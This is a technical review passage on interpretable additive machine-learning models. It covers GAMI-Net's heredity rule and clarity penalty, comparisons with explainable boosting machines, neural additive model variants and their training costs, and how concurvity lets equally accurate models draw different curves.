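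Yang and colleagues also use the variances to show readers which charts matter most. A term's importance ratio is its variance divided by the sum of all the terms' variances. In the four-case example, the curve for x₁, the curve for x₂ and their surface have ratios of 64%, 29% and 7%.

These ratios are less reliable when features overlap. If two copies of a feature share an effect of ∓3 equally, each curve is ∓1.5 and has a variance of 2.25. Their variances add up to 4.5, but a single curve with the whole effect would have a variance of 9. Each copy therefore ranks lower than a single curve would, and the algorithm is more likely to prune it.

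### A pair needs a parent

GAMI-Net considers a pair only if at least one of its two features kept its curve in the first stage. Statisticians call this rule weak heredity. (Strong heredity would require both.) In symbols, if S₁ is the set of features with curves and S₂ the set of pairs with surfaces, then

(j, k) in S₂ requires j in S₁ or k in S₁

The rule can greatly shorten the search. If only six of 100 features keep their curves, 579 of the 4,950 pairs qualify. Yang and colleagues also argue that a model with an interaction but no main effects is harder to interpret, and they cite a review of published factorial experiments in which interactions usually came with main effects.

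This drawback is clearest for an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent and balanced, and the outcome is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. The average outcome is 0 for every value of either feature, so both curves are flat and the algorithm prunes them. The pair then has no parent, so it never becomes a candidate. GAMI-Net predicts 0 for every case, although FAST would have ranked this pair first and a single surface would fit the data perfectly.

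Real features are rarely so evenly balanced, and a small imbalance can be enough to keep the pair eligible. If x₂ is 1 in 60% of cases, x₁ has a small main effect of ∓0.2. Without noise, the curve for x₁ lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.96. This 4% reduction exceeds the 1% tolerance, so the algorithm keeps x₁ and the pair remains eligible. But if the outcome has noise with a variance of 10, the error only falls from 11 to 10.96. The algorithm then drops x₁ and excludes the pair, although the pair's surface would have reduced the error by about 9%.

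Yang and colleagues tested the heredity rule by switching it off, and accuracy hardly changed on any of their three datasets. That isn't strong evidence that the rule is harmless, because it excluded little that mattered and none of the datasets contains an interaction between features without main effects. On a bank's marketing data, GAMI-Net kept 11 of 16 main-effect curves, so the rule excluded only 10 of 120 pairs. On Bikeshare it kept 9 of 12, so the rule excluded 3 of 66. The third dataset is artificial, and both of its true pairs consist of features with main effects.

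### The clarity penalty

To measure how much a curve hⱼ overlaps with a surface fⱼₖ that shares its feature xⱼ, Yang and colleagues define

Ω(hⱼ, fⱼₖ) = |(1/n) Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)|

where the sum runs over the training cases. They call the goal "marginal clarity". The total loss is the prediction error plus λ times the sum of Ω over every curve and every surface that uses the same feature. A larger λ means a stronger penalty.

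In the purified version of the four-case example, the curve for x₁ is −3, −3, +3 and +3, and the surface is +1, −1, −1 and +1. Their products are −3, +3, −3 and +3, which average zero, so Ω is 0. If the surface takes over a third of the main effect, the curve becomes −2, −2, +2 and +2, the surface becomes 0, −2, 0 and +2, and the predictions stay the same. The products are then 0, 4, 0 and 4, so Ω is 2. Because training penalizes Ω, it favors the first version.

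However, Ω compares the surface only with the curve the model has fitted, so it can miss a main effect in the surface. Suppose x₁ takes the values −1, 0 and +1 equally often, its curve is a straight line (−1, 0, +1), and the surface contains a U-shaped effect of x₁ (+1, −2, +1). The products of the two are −1, 0 and +1, which average to 0, so Ω is 0 even though the U shape belongs in the curve. Ω is also 0 if the curve is flat, whatever the surface contains. If the algorithm pruned the curve for one of a pair's features, there is no curve to compare with the surface, so the surface can contain that feature's whole main effect without penalty.

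*pureGAM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes the general version of this criticism. Marginal clarity rules out an interaction's overlap with one particular curve, while the functional ANOVA condition rules out overlap with every function of either feature. The paper concludes that GAMI-Net's charts are not guaranteed to be unique.

Sun and colleagues' own model enforces the full condition during training. For a categorical feature, it uses an encoding that satisfies the condition whatever the weights are. If categories A, B and C have 3, 4 and 2 cases, and A and B contribute a and b, the encoding sets C's contribution to −1.5a − 2b, so the average over all cases is zero. For numerical features, the model estimates the data distribution with a smoother and trains all the terms together. Sun and colleagues argue that fitting curves before surfaces is not optimal under the full condition.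 GAMI-Net's third stage deals with part of this problem, but only after the algorithm has chosen its terms.

### How strong should the penalty be?

Yang and colleagues trained GAMI-Net with different values of λ and recorded the test error and the total Ω, which they call the clarity loss.

| Model | Simulation: RMSE | Simulation: clarity loss | Bank: AUC | Bank: clarity loss | Bikeshare: RMSE | Bikeshare: clarity loss |
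|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMI-Net, λ = 1 | 1.044 | 0.0003 | 0.919 | 0.0015 | 55.8 | 0.0005 |
| GAMI-Net, λ = 0.1 | 1.058 | 0.0002 | 0.933 | 0.028 | 53.7 | 0.0007 |
| GAMI-Net, λ = 0.01 | 1.056 | 0.0006 | 0.934 | 0.074 | 53.4 | 0.0014 |
| GAMI-Net, λ = 0.001 | 1.058 | 0.0024 | 0.934 | 0.37 | 53.7 | 0.0050 |
| GAMI-Net, λ = 0.0001 | 1.072 | 0.0037 | 0.933 | 1.51 | 53.6 | 0.0137 |
| EBM | 1.799 | 0.0007 | 0.932 | 1.02 | 57.5 | 0.0026 |

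On the real datasets, raising λ to 0.1 barely affects accuracy and cuts the clarity loss by a factor of about 20 on Bikeshare and 50 on the bank data. At λ = 1, accuracy drops on both. One likely reason is that a model can also lower the clarity loss by shrinking its curves and surfaces, including the parts that reflect real effects. Yang and colleagues chose 0.1 for the real data and 1 for the simulation.

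As with the hospital records, fitting the curves first didn't keep the terms apart on the bank data. With almost no penalty, GAMI-Net had a higher clarity loss than the EBM. The EBM's clarity loss was 36 times that of GAMI-Net at λ = 0.1. The EBM's total covers more surfaces, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

### Penalty or purification?

Purification is exact and can't reduce accuracy. The penalty is approximate and changes the model, but the model's charts can then be read without an extra step after training.

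Yang and colleagues preferred a penalty partly because they considered purification suitable only for piecewise constant functions, such as sums of trees. In *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) purify the surfaces of their model GAMI-Lin-T, which are made of trees with sloping pieces instead of flat steps. They compute a surface's value for every training case, fit two curves to those values, subtract the curves from the surface, and add them to the model's main effects. The method needs only the surface's values, so it should also work on GAMI-Net's networks after training.

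Hu and colleagues' data on home loans suggest that this would be worthwhile. The models predicted which of a million loans would get into trouble, and one feature was the number of quarters between the prediction and the date it refers to. GAMI-Net's curve for this feature was flatter than the purified model's because one of its interaction surfaces still contained part of the main effect. The EBM had the same problem.

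### A simulation with 94 useless features

Yang and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 100 features, of which only the first six affect the outcome:

y = 8(x₁ − ½)² + 0.1e^(−8x₂ + 4) + 3 sin(2πx₃x₄) + 5e^(−2(2x₅ − 1)² − ½[15x₆ + 12(2x₅ − 1)² − 13]²) + noise

The formula has two single-feature terms and two pairwise terms. After purification, x₃, x₄, x₅ and x₆ also have main effects, so the correct decomposition has six curves and two surfaces.

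With 10,000 rows and evenly spread features, GAMI-Net found exactly those. Its RMSE was 1.044, and since the noise has a standard deviation of 1, no model could do much better. Pruning the surfaces raised the training error and lowered the held-out error, as one would expect if the deleted surfaces had been fitting noise.

The EBM used 100 curves and 20 surfaces, and its RMSE was 1.155 in training and 1.799 on new data. The eight true terms had only about 80% of the total importance, and the rest was spread over terms that should have been flat. But its first six curves and first two surfaces had roughly the right shapes, so a reader who looked only at the most important charts would have learned much the same from the EBM as from GAMI-Net.

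The EBM could not have found the short list of terms by itself, because it keeps every curve and Yang and colleagues fixed it at 20 pairs when only two were real. They left the other settings at their defaults.

### The bank's customers

The Bank Marketing dataset describes 45,211 clients of a bank, and the task is to predict who will open a fixed-term deposit. GAMI-Net kept 11 of the 16 curves and 8 of the 20 surfaces it trained. The three most important features were the length of the last phone call, the type of contact and the month. The strongest pairs were day with month, and housing loan with month. The chart makes it easy to spot a flaw: the bank can't know how long a call will last before making it, so it can't use the model to decide whom to call.

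GAMI-Net's AUC was 0.933 and the EBM's was 0.932, a difference well within the variation between runs. With the current default of three pairs per feature, an EBM would have 64 charts here (16 curves and 48 surfaces), while GAMI-Net has 19.

Pruning doesn't always leave a short model. On Bikeshare, GAMI-Net kept 9 of 12 curves and all 20 surfaces. Because pruning removed no surfaces, the limit of 20 was probably too low for that dataset.

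### Is GAMI-Net easier to interpret than an EBM?

Yang and colleagues claim that GAMI-Net is easier to interpret than an explainable boosting machine because it has fewer, better-separated terms and smoother curves. They did not test this claim on readers.

The claim about fewer terms holds up best, but GAMI-Net's advantage is mostly that it selects terms automatically. According to InterpretML's *Releases*, the EBM software has had a function for removing terms since August 2023, so a user could sort an EBM's terms by importance and apply the same 1% rule. The user could also retrain without the rejected terms, since InterpretML accepts a list of terms to exclude. Few users are likely to do this, and on the simulated data the current EBM default would produce 500 surfaces.

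Smoothness is harder to judge. On the bank data, the EBM's curve for age fluctuates above 80, and Yang and colleagues rightly doubt that a client's behaviour changes so much between 80 and 90. But a smooth curve can also be wrong, as the spline's was for the lung measurement. All the parts of the simulated function are smooth, which suits a network. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) found that, on simulated data, unrestricted networks did better than XGBoost on smooth functions and worse on functions with jumps. Yang and colleagues expect the same split between GAMI-Net and the EBM, but none of their simulations has jumps. The EBM software has since gained its smoothing phase.

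### Later tests

Hu and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2023. Two of its five authors also wrote the GAMI-Net paper, and the team chose GAMI-Net's settings in consultation with its developers, so the comparison isn't fully independent. But they also tuned the EBM and gave both models the same number of pairs. They used four artificial functions with 30 features, ten of which affect the outcome, and measured mean squared error, for which the best possible score is 0.25. These are the results with 50,000 rows.

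| Simulated function | Correlation between features | GAMI-Net | EBM | GAMI-Lin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs interact | 0 | 0.297 | 0.320 | 0.307 |
| All 45 pairs interact | 0.5 | 0.290 | 0.891 | 0.318 |
| Eight pairs of different shapes | 0 | 0.266 | 0.293 | 0.269 |
| Eight pairs of different shapes | 0.5 | 0.342 | 0.413 | 0.275 |
| Four pairs, two of them wavy | 0 | 0.431 | 0.321 | 0.278 |
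| Four pairs, two of them wavy | 0.5 | 0.460 | 0.505 | 0.286 |
| Includes three-feature interactions | 0 | 0.570 | 0.685 | 0.603 |
| Includes three-feature interactions | 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.953 | 0.372 |

When the features are unrelated, GAMI-Net and the EBM usually perform similarly. With a correlation of 0.5, the EBM does much worse on two of the four functions, and ten times as much data didn't close the gap. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the order of training. When features are correlated, the curves absorb part of the interactions, and an EBM never refits its curves after adding the surfaces, whereas GAMI-Net does so in its third stage. GAMI-Lin-T gets a similar result by alternating between fitting curves and surfaces, and it did worse when limited to a single round.

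This is stronger evidence for GAMI-Net than the 2020 simulation is, because later changes to the EBM software don't remove the cause. The software can boost curves and surfaces together if the user lists the terms by hand, but the curves must then use the same number of bins as the surfaces.

GAMI-Net's weak point in these tests was the choice of candidate pairs. It searches for pairs only once, and pruning can't add a pair that FAST missed. FAST missed both wavy pairs in three of the four settings that Hu and colleagues describe for GAMI-Net and the EBM at 50,000 rows, all except the EBM with unrelated features. In the test with eight pairs and correlated features, FAST missed two weaker pairs because other pairs, whose features were correlated with those in the strong pairs, ranked higher. GAMI-Lin-T found all eight by searching again after fitting the first batch.

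The same thing happened with the home loans. FAST filled much of GAMI-Net's list of ten with pairs involving a rare warning sign that applied to only 0.2% of loans. GAMI-Net pruned four of the ten, but the pair of unemployment and credit score, which ranked near the top in GAMI-Lin-T, was not on the list. A longer list included that pair and improved the accuracy. With ten pairs, the AUC was 0.850 for GAMI-Net, 0.853 for the EBM and 0.856 for GAMI-Lin-T, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across splits.

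### The version people can use now

Yang and colleagues released their original code in TensorFlow. A later version, with quite different default settings, is part of PiML, a Python toolbox for interpretable models.

| Setting | 2020 paper | PiML |
|---|---|---|
| Network for a curve | 5 layers of 40 units | 1 layer of 20 units |
| Network for a surface | 5 layers of 40 units | 2 layers of 20 units |
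| Maximum number of pairs | 20 | 10 |
| Maximum passes in each stage | 5,000, 5,000 and 500 | 1,000 in each |
| Pruning tolerance | 1% | 1% |
| Clarity penalty, λ | 0.1 (1 in the simulation) | 0.1 |
| Starting point | random weights | a rough spline model |

By default, the network for a curve now has 61 parameters instead of 6,681, and the network for a surface has 501 instead of 6,721. To make up for the smaller networks, the software first fits a spline GAM to a sample of the data, trains each network to imitate one of the GAM's curves or surfaces, and then starts normal training from there. The accuracy figures from 2020 and 2023 come from the large networks, so they may not apply to a model trained with these defaults.

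PiML also replaces any input value outside the training range with the nearest value inside it. This keeps a network's curve flat past the last data point, like an EBM's, where it would otherwise continue in a straight line. Users can switch off the heredity rule, which is sensible if they suspect an interaction without main effects, or choose which pairs to include. PiML's user guide, *GAMI-Net*, repeats the claim that smooth curves are easier to interpret than an EBM's, but gives no new evidence for it.

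## What does training by gradient descent make possible, and what does it cost?

Gradient descent can train a NAM together with any other component whose error changes smoothly with its parameters. A tree's split thresholds don't meet this condition. Moving a split from age 67.0 to 67.1 changes nothing unless a patient's age lies in between, in which case that patient's prediction jumps. Boosting avoids this problem because it never revises a tree after adding it.

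Boosted trees work well for a single outcome. Networks make it easier to share curves among several outcomes, put an additive model inside a larger one, predict more than an average, and learn from rows with no recorded outcome. Trees can do some of these things too, usually with more work.

### Sharing curves among tasks

Multitask learning trains one model on several related outcomes, so that the data for each outcome help with the others. In the multitask NAM that Agarwal and colleagues propose, each feature has several small networks, and each task adds them up with its own weights:

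fₜⱼ(xⱼ) = Σₛ wₜⱼₛ hⱼₛ(xⱼ)

Here hⱼₛ is network s for feature j, and wₜⱼₛ is the weight that task t gives it. For each task, the sum is still one curve per feature, so readers can ignore the networks.

Agarwal and colleagues compared separate NAMs with a multitask NAM on six artificial tasks with three features. The curves for x₀ and x₁ are the same in every task, which suits the multitask NAM. The curve for x₂ is sin(10x₂), cos(15x₂), their sum, or the negative of one of these. With 2,500 training rows, the mean squared error averaged over the tasks was 1.083 for the separate NAMs and 0.712 for the multitask NAM. The noise has a standard deviation of 5/6, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.69. The multitask NAM therefore removed nearly all the avoidable error.

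The gain on real data was much smaller. On COMPAS, the team treated men and women as two tasks. The AUC rose from 0.716 to 0.723 for women and from 0.735 to 0.737 for men, well within the variation between test splits. The charts changed more. The seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men. The race curve also showed a lower risk for Black women than for Black men, but a higher risk for white and Hispanic women than for men of the same group. Men make up 81% of the data, so a single curve for both sexes mostly describes men.

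An EBM can imitate multitask training with pairwise surfaces. Separate curves for men and women are equivalent to a GA²M with a surface pairing sex with each of the other features, and an EBM user can list those pairs by hand. For several outcomes of the same type, the user can stack the rows, add a column for the task, and pair that column with every feature. The surfaces then show how each task differs from the curves that all the tasks share.

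This would work for x₀ and x₁ in the artificial tasks but not for x₂. The six curves for x₂ average to zero, so the tasks have no common curve. The multitask NAM can still use one network for both sin(10x₂) and −sin(10x₂) by giving it a positive weight in one task and a negative weight in the other.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote that neither EBMs nor any major boosted-tree package supported multitask learning. This still seems to be true of EBMs, since InterpretML's published settings include no such option, but in 2023 XGBoost added experimental trees that predict several outcomes at once.

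Extra networks also take more computation. Radenovic and colleagues tried five networks per feature instead of one on CoverType, a dataset for predicting which of seven types of tree cover a patch of forest has. The NAM's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.2%, but it had five times as many parameters and ran at a fifth of the speed.

### A readable part of a larger model

Agarwal and colleagues also used a NAM to estimate which Covid-19 patients benefit from which treatments, with records of more than 3,000 patients. Nobody can observe one patient's benefit directly, because the patient either received the drug or didn't. The NAM therefore produces the parameters of a second model, which predicts death, and the two train together. A simple model of this kind is

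log-odds of death = a(x) + Σ bₜ(x) × treatmentₜ

where x is the patient's information, treatmentₜ is 1 if the patient received treatment t and 0 otherwise, and a and each bₜ are additive models. A negative bₜ means that the treatment goes with a lower risk.

Suppose the model gives a patient a 30% risk of death and the patient survives. The derivative of the error with respect to the score is then 0.3. Backpropagation passes this derivative to the curves of every drug the patient received, and zero to the curves of the other drugs. Each drug's curves are therefore trained only on patients who took it, while the rest of the model is trained on everyone.

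One feature was the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell, which rises with inflammation. As this ratio rose, the estimated benefit of anticoagulants and of NSAIDs (anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen) fell, while that of glucocorticoids, which are stronger anti-inflammatories, increased slightly. Agarwal and colleagues find this medically plausible. But if doctors gave a drug mainly to sicker patients, its curve would mix the drug's effect with the effect of being sicker, however easy the curve is to read.

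Gradient descent can also train splines, so the paper overstates the case when it says that being differentiable makes NAMs the only nonlinear GAMs suited to this task. *neuralGAM* (2025), which presents an R package for additive networks, describes another package, deepregression, that embeds spline terms in a neural network. Boosting could also fit trees to the rates of change in the example above, but someone would have to write the training code. An EBM can start from another model's scores, but InterpretML can't train the two together.

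### Predicting a whole distribution

Most GAMs predict an average. Two districts might both have an expected house price of $300,000, with prices within $20,000 of that in one and within $150,000 in the other. *Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape* (Thielmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2024) extends the NAM to predict this spread as well. Its model, NAMLSS, has a separate sum of curves for each parameter of a distribution. For a normal distribution, one sum gives the mean, μ, and another, passed through a function that keeps it positive, gives the standard deviation, σ.

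The model trains by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, which for one case is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

If the prediction is wrong by 2, the loss is about 2.9 when σ is 1 and 2.1 when σ is 2. If the prediction is exactly right, the loss is 0.9 when σ is 1 and 1.6 when σ is 2. Training therefore raises σ for the kinds of cases where errors are large and lowers it where they are small.

On California Housing, the charts show that prices vary more in districts with higher incomes and less in areas far from the big cities. A model that predicts only the average price can't show either pattern.

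NAMLSS comes in two versions, one with a network for every combination of feature and distribution parameter, and one with a single multi-output network per feature. Across the real datasets in the paper, their average ranks on log-likelihood were 1.9 and 1.6 respectively, against 6.5 for EBMs and 7.4 for NAMs.

Much of that gap comes from how Thielmann and colleagues scored the other models. EBMs and NAMs don't predict a standard deviation (σ), so the team gave them that of the outcome itself, which treats their predictions as no more precise than guessing the average every time. On California Housing the EBM scored 4,202 (lower is better), and the two versions of NAMLSS scored 2,667 and 2,329. If these are totals over a test set of about 4,128 districts, the EBM's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.45 on a scale where the outcome's is 1. With that σ, the EBM would have scored about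 2,500, between the two versions of NAMLSS.

A fairer comparison is with gamboostLSS, which also fits a sum of curves for each parameter of the predicted distribution, but by boosting, so predicting a distribution doesn't require neural networks. NAMLSS beat it easily on California Housing (gamboostLSS scored 3,812) but only narrowly on medical bill data (172.6 against 173.0) and FICO (1,160 against 1,191).

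EBM software doesn't seem to model the spread of outcomes yet. It has training objectives for counts and for skewed amounts, but it predicts a single number per case. A user could get readable curves for the spread by training a second EBM on the first one's squared errors on held-out cases. NAMLSS requires the user to choose a family of distributions in advance, and Thielmann and colleagues warn that this choice can strongly affect the results.

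### Trees that gradient descent can train

NODE-GAM, from Chang and colleagues, combines ideas from EBMs and NAMs. It consists of trees, so its curves can jump, but the trees are soft enough for gradient descent to train them all together. It adapts NODE, an unrestricted network of soft trees.

Each tree in NODE makes the same comparison at every node of a given depth, so a tree with four levels makes four comparisons and has 16 leaves. Two changes make the trees trainable by gradient descent. Each comparison uses a weighted mixture of the features instead of one feature, and near the threshold it returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, so a case can fall partly on both sides. The trees form layers, and later trees receive the outputs of earlier ones.

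The mixing lets features interact freely, so Chang and colleagues restrict it in three ways. Every level of a tree uses the same feature weights. A temperature setting falls to zero over the first 4,000 training steps, which pushes the weights in each tree toward a single feature until that feature has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. A gate multiplies each connection between two trees by the overlap of their feature weights.

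Suppose early in training one tree has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on age, blood pressure and body temperature, and a later tree has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The gate between them is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.31, so some of the first tree's output reaches the second. When the annealing temperature reaches zero, the first tree uses only age and the second only blood pressure, so the gate falls to 0. If both used only age, the gate would be 1. The model therefore mixes features for the first 4,000 steps and is exactly additive afterwards.

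The version with pairwise interactions, NODE-GA²M, gives each tree two sets of feature weights, which alternate from one level to the next. Its gates connect only trees that have converged on the same two features. After training, the software adds up the trees for each feature and each pair to produce the curves and surfaces.

NODE-GA²M selects its pairs during training, so it doesn't need FAST and avoids some of FAST's mistakes. But the list of pairs it selects isn't necessarily short. Chang and colleagues mention 67 interactions on a version of Bikeshare with 11 features, and 154 on MIMIC-II with 17. Eleven features form only 55 pairs, and 17 form 136. Each total equals the number of possible pairs plus one curve per feature and an intercept, so the model seems to have used all of them.

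### Learning from rows without outcomes

A hospital may have thousands of patient records but know the outcome for only a few. Pre-training can use the rest. Chang and colleagues hid 15% of the input values at random and trained NODE-GAM to fill them in, which requires no outcomes. They then replaced the final layer, which weights the trees, and trained the model on the few rows with outcomes, updating only the new layer for the first 500 steps. This second stage of training therefore starts with the features and thresholds that the trees learned in pre-training.

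The NODE-GAM paper tested pre-training with outcomes for 0.5% to 10% of the rows, which is about 35 to 700 people for Churn, a dataset of 7,043 customers. Pre-training improved NODE-GAM on every dataset except Income, by up to 6% in AUC on MIMIC-II. The pre-trained model did better than EBMs on three of six datasets, by up to 10% on Churn. Each figure comes from three random splits, and results can vary a lot with a few dozen labelled rows.

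InterpretML's settings include nothing like this. An EBM's trees all come from residuals, and a row without an outcome has no residual.

### Sharing basis functions across features

A NAM needs a whole network for every feature, even when many of the curves look alike. Radenovic and colleagues' Neural Basis Model (NBM) has a single network with 100 outputs, called basis functions, and builds every curve from them:

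fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σₖ aᵢₖ hₖ(xᵢ)

All features share the basis functions hₖ, and only the 100 weights aᵢₖ differ between them. The NBM learns these functions from the data, whereas an ordinary spline's are fixed in advance. As with the multitask NAM, readers only need to look at the finished curves.

The NBM's shared network has 62,820 parameters, and each feature adds 101. A NAM has 6,402 parameters per feature. With ten features, the two models are about the same size. With 100, the NAM has about 640,000 parameters and the NBM 73,000. With 1,000, the NAM has 6.4 million and the NBM 164,000.

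The smaller model, the NBM, is also faster. On the 39 columns of FICO, a single graphics processor (GPU) handled 821,000 rows a second with the NBM and 123,000 with the NAM. When the models also included every pair of columns, the rates fell to 30,000 and 6,000. The NBM uses another shared network for the pairs, with two inputs and 200 outputs.

The saving is largest for sparse data. The Newsgroups collection of news articles has 146,016 features, one for each word in its vocabulary, but a typical article contains only about 150 of those words. The NBM computes the basis functions for "word absent" once and reuses the result, while a NAM runs a separate network for every absent word. A NAM would need 984 million parameters and handle only 23 articles a second, compared with about 9,000 for the NBM. Radenovic and colleagues couldn't finish training a NAM or an EBM on these data. A reader could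 look up the charts for the words in one article, but couldn't read all 146,016.

Even with shared functions, Radenovic and colleagues expect to need feature selection beyond about 10,000 features, or a million sparse ones. A jump that only one feature has, such as the drop at 332 in the lung measurement, may also be hard to build from functions shared by all features.

### Starting from a straight line

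IGANN, the interpretable generalized additive neural network, boosts small networks instead of trees. According to *neuralGAM*, IGANN begins with a linear effect for every feature and then adds shallow, sparse networks. A curve departs from the straight line only if that improves the prediction, so the chart is easy to read when an effect is linear. An EBM represents the same effect as a series of steps. A NAM has to learn it from a random starting curve, although Agarwal and colleagues found that NAMs end up close to a straight line in that case.

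### What training costs

No single test covers all these models, and the published ones used very different equipment.

| Model | Test by | Hardware | Copies averaged | Tuning for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | Agarwal and colleagues | Tesla P100 GPUs | 20 | five settings and the type of network |
| NBM | Radenovic and colleagues | eight V100 GPUs | none | five settings |
| NODE-GAM | Chang and colleagues | one Titan Xp GPU, 4 CPUs, 8 GB of memory | none | about a dozen settings, up to 20 hours per run |
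| EBM | Chang and colleagues | 32 CPUs, 120 GB of memory | 100 | number of pairs |

Averaging copies of a NAM multiplies the computation it needs. Agarwal and colleagues averaged 20 copies for each test split, so testing on five splits required training 100 NAMs, not counting the search for good settings. When Chang and colleagues instead trained single NAMs with the published settings, the AUC fell from 0.830 to 0.824 on MIMIC-II and from 0.980 to 0.975 on the fraud data. Averaging helps NAMs with ExU units most, because their individual curves are the most erratic. With standard units, the AUC on MIMIC-II fell only from 0.829 to 0.827.

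The original NAM software can be slow to train even on a GPU, because it runs the feature networks one after another and leaves most of the GPU idle. With around 100 features, it took about 20 times as long to train as an NBM. Radenovic and colleagues rewrote it to run the networks in parallel, which made it 2 to 10 times faster, but it was still about five times slower than the NBM.

The number of features seems to limit EBMs more than the number of rows does. Chang and colleagues could train an EBM on Higgs, a physics dataset with 11 million rows and 28 features, but not on Epsilon, which has 500,000 rows and 2,000 features. However, their EBMs used 100 inner and 100 outer bags, so every step on a feature took 10,000 trees. Today's default is 14 trees per step, so this result is only weak evidence that the current software would fail on Epsilon.

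The Epsilon dataset has about two million possible feature pairs, too many for a NAM or an NBM to run with all of them. NODE-GA²M could run because the user sets its number of trees (up to 4,000 in these tests), which doesn't grow with the number of pairs. Including pairs didn't lower its error on Epsilon, though.

Tuning also takes effort. Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's settings, apart from bagging, made little difference. Using NODE-GA²M's default settings instead of tuned ones raised its error by 0.4% to 3.7% on six large datasets. Radenovic and colleagues report that a NAM needs carefully chosen penalties and dropout to do well, while an NBM gains little from them.

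The most recent timings come from *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), in which Billa, Orlandi and colleagues trained interpretable models on 216 real datasets. Every model ran on one CPU core with 16 GB of memory and no GPU. Tuning could run for up to 50 rounds within 100 minutes, and the final training run for up to five minutes.

IGANN took the longest of the models Billa and colleagues timed on a single core. Both IGANN and EBMs needed roughly 10 to 100 times as much computation as the simplest models, such as linear regression or a single decision tree. Billa and colleagues think a GPU would speed up IGANN considerably. An EBM would also train faster on an ordinary computer with several cores, which could train its 14 copies at the same time.

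These timings suggest that an EBM is the faster choice on small and medium-sized tables without a GPU. Billa and colleagues included only two modern additive models, the EBM and IGANN, partly because both have mature software, so there are no comparable timings to show whether this also holds for NAMs, NODE-GAM, NBMs or GAMI-Net.

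## Why do equally accurate models disagree about the data?

Two additive models can make nearly the same predictions from quite different curves, even if neither has any interaction surfaces to purify. This happens because training can divide an effect among the curves of related features in many ways, and because each training method favours curves of a certain shape.

### Concurvity

Concurvity is dependence among the transformed features, the numbers that the curves return. It is perfect when a set of curves, not all flat, adds up to the same constant for every case. Adding those curves to a trained model and subtracting the constant from the intercept changes several charts without changing any predictions.

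Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give an example with two features. X₁ is a random number Z from a normal distribution, X₂ is its absolute value |Z|, and the outcome Y equals X₂. The obvious model has a flat curve for X₁ and a straight line for X₂. But |x₁| − x₂ is zero in every case, so any model of the form

f₁(x₁) = a|x₁| and f₂(x₂) = (1 − a)x₂

also predicts perfectly. With a = 0.5, both features seem to matter equally. With a = 1, only X₁ seems to matter. With a = 3, the curve for X₂ is −2x₂, so a higher X₂ seems to lower the outcome, even though the outcome is X₂.

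Checking the correlation between the features would not reveal the problem, because X₁ is negative as often as positive and so has a correlation of 0 with X₂. The correlation appears only after the curves transform the features. An ordinary NAM split the effect between the two curves, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

More data would not help here, because X₁ completely determines X₂. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from concurvity that exists only in a particular training sample. A flexible network can return almost any values at the training points, so even two independent features can be interchangeable in a small dataset. That ambiguity can disappear as the dataset grows.

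Pfeuffer and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage for a model with two terms. Let ρ be the highest correlation that any function of one input can have with any function of the other. Then

mean squared error of a curve ≤ mean squared error of the predictions / (1 − ρ²)

where the prediction error excludes the noise in the outcomes. A curve's error can be at most 1.3 times the prediction error if ρ is 0.5, but 5.3 times if ρ is 0.9 and 50 times if ρ is 0.99. In the example with Z, ρ is 1 and there is no limit. Good predictions are therefore reasonable evidence for the curves of weakly related features, and poor evidence for the curves of strongly related ones.

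On California Housing, the curve for median income looks much the same whether or not the training discourages overlap, because it has little correlation with the other features. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026), which used an ordinary network with a penalty on interactions, also found that the curves for median income and house age hardly changed at any strength of the penalty, while those for latitude and longitude kept drifting until the penalty was strong.

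### A penalty on overlapping curves

Siems and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

λ × average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

The average is 0 if no two curves' contributions are correlated and 1 if every pair is perfectly correlated. Training recalculates it for each batch of cases, starting after the first 5% of steps. The method requires gradient descent, so it works for NAMs but not for the boosted trees in an EBM. In the example with Z, it changed the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy.

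The penalty reduced accuracy more on California Housing. It cut the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the test RMSE from about 0.58 to 0.64, averaged over 60 NAMs with different starting weights. Siems and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy acceptable. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report an RMSE on this dataset of 0.735 for linear regression and 0.572 for a NAM. The increase of about 0.06 from the penalty is more than a third of that difference.

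In return, the charts became more consistent. The contributions of the number of households and the population, which had largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, were both small with it. Feature importance also varied less between the 60 runs, although the importances of some related features, such as latitude and longitude, fell into two clusters, presumably because some runs gave most of the effect to one feature and some to the other. When two features are identical, the penalty makes the network use only one of them, and which one is a matter of chance.

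Zero correlation also doesn't mean independence, as X₁ and X₂ show. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* tested the penalty on data where the features had a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome was min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂. As the penalty got stronger, the contributions became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly.

A more basic problem is that the correct curves may themselves be correlated. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and the features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The true contributions, x₁ and x₂, then also have a correlation of 0.9, so the penalty applies even to the correct curves. A model can avoid the penalty by using 1.9x₁ as the curve for x₁ and a flat curve for x₂, but this leaves a variance of 0.19 unexplained and hides the real effect of x₂.

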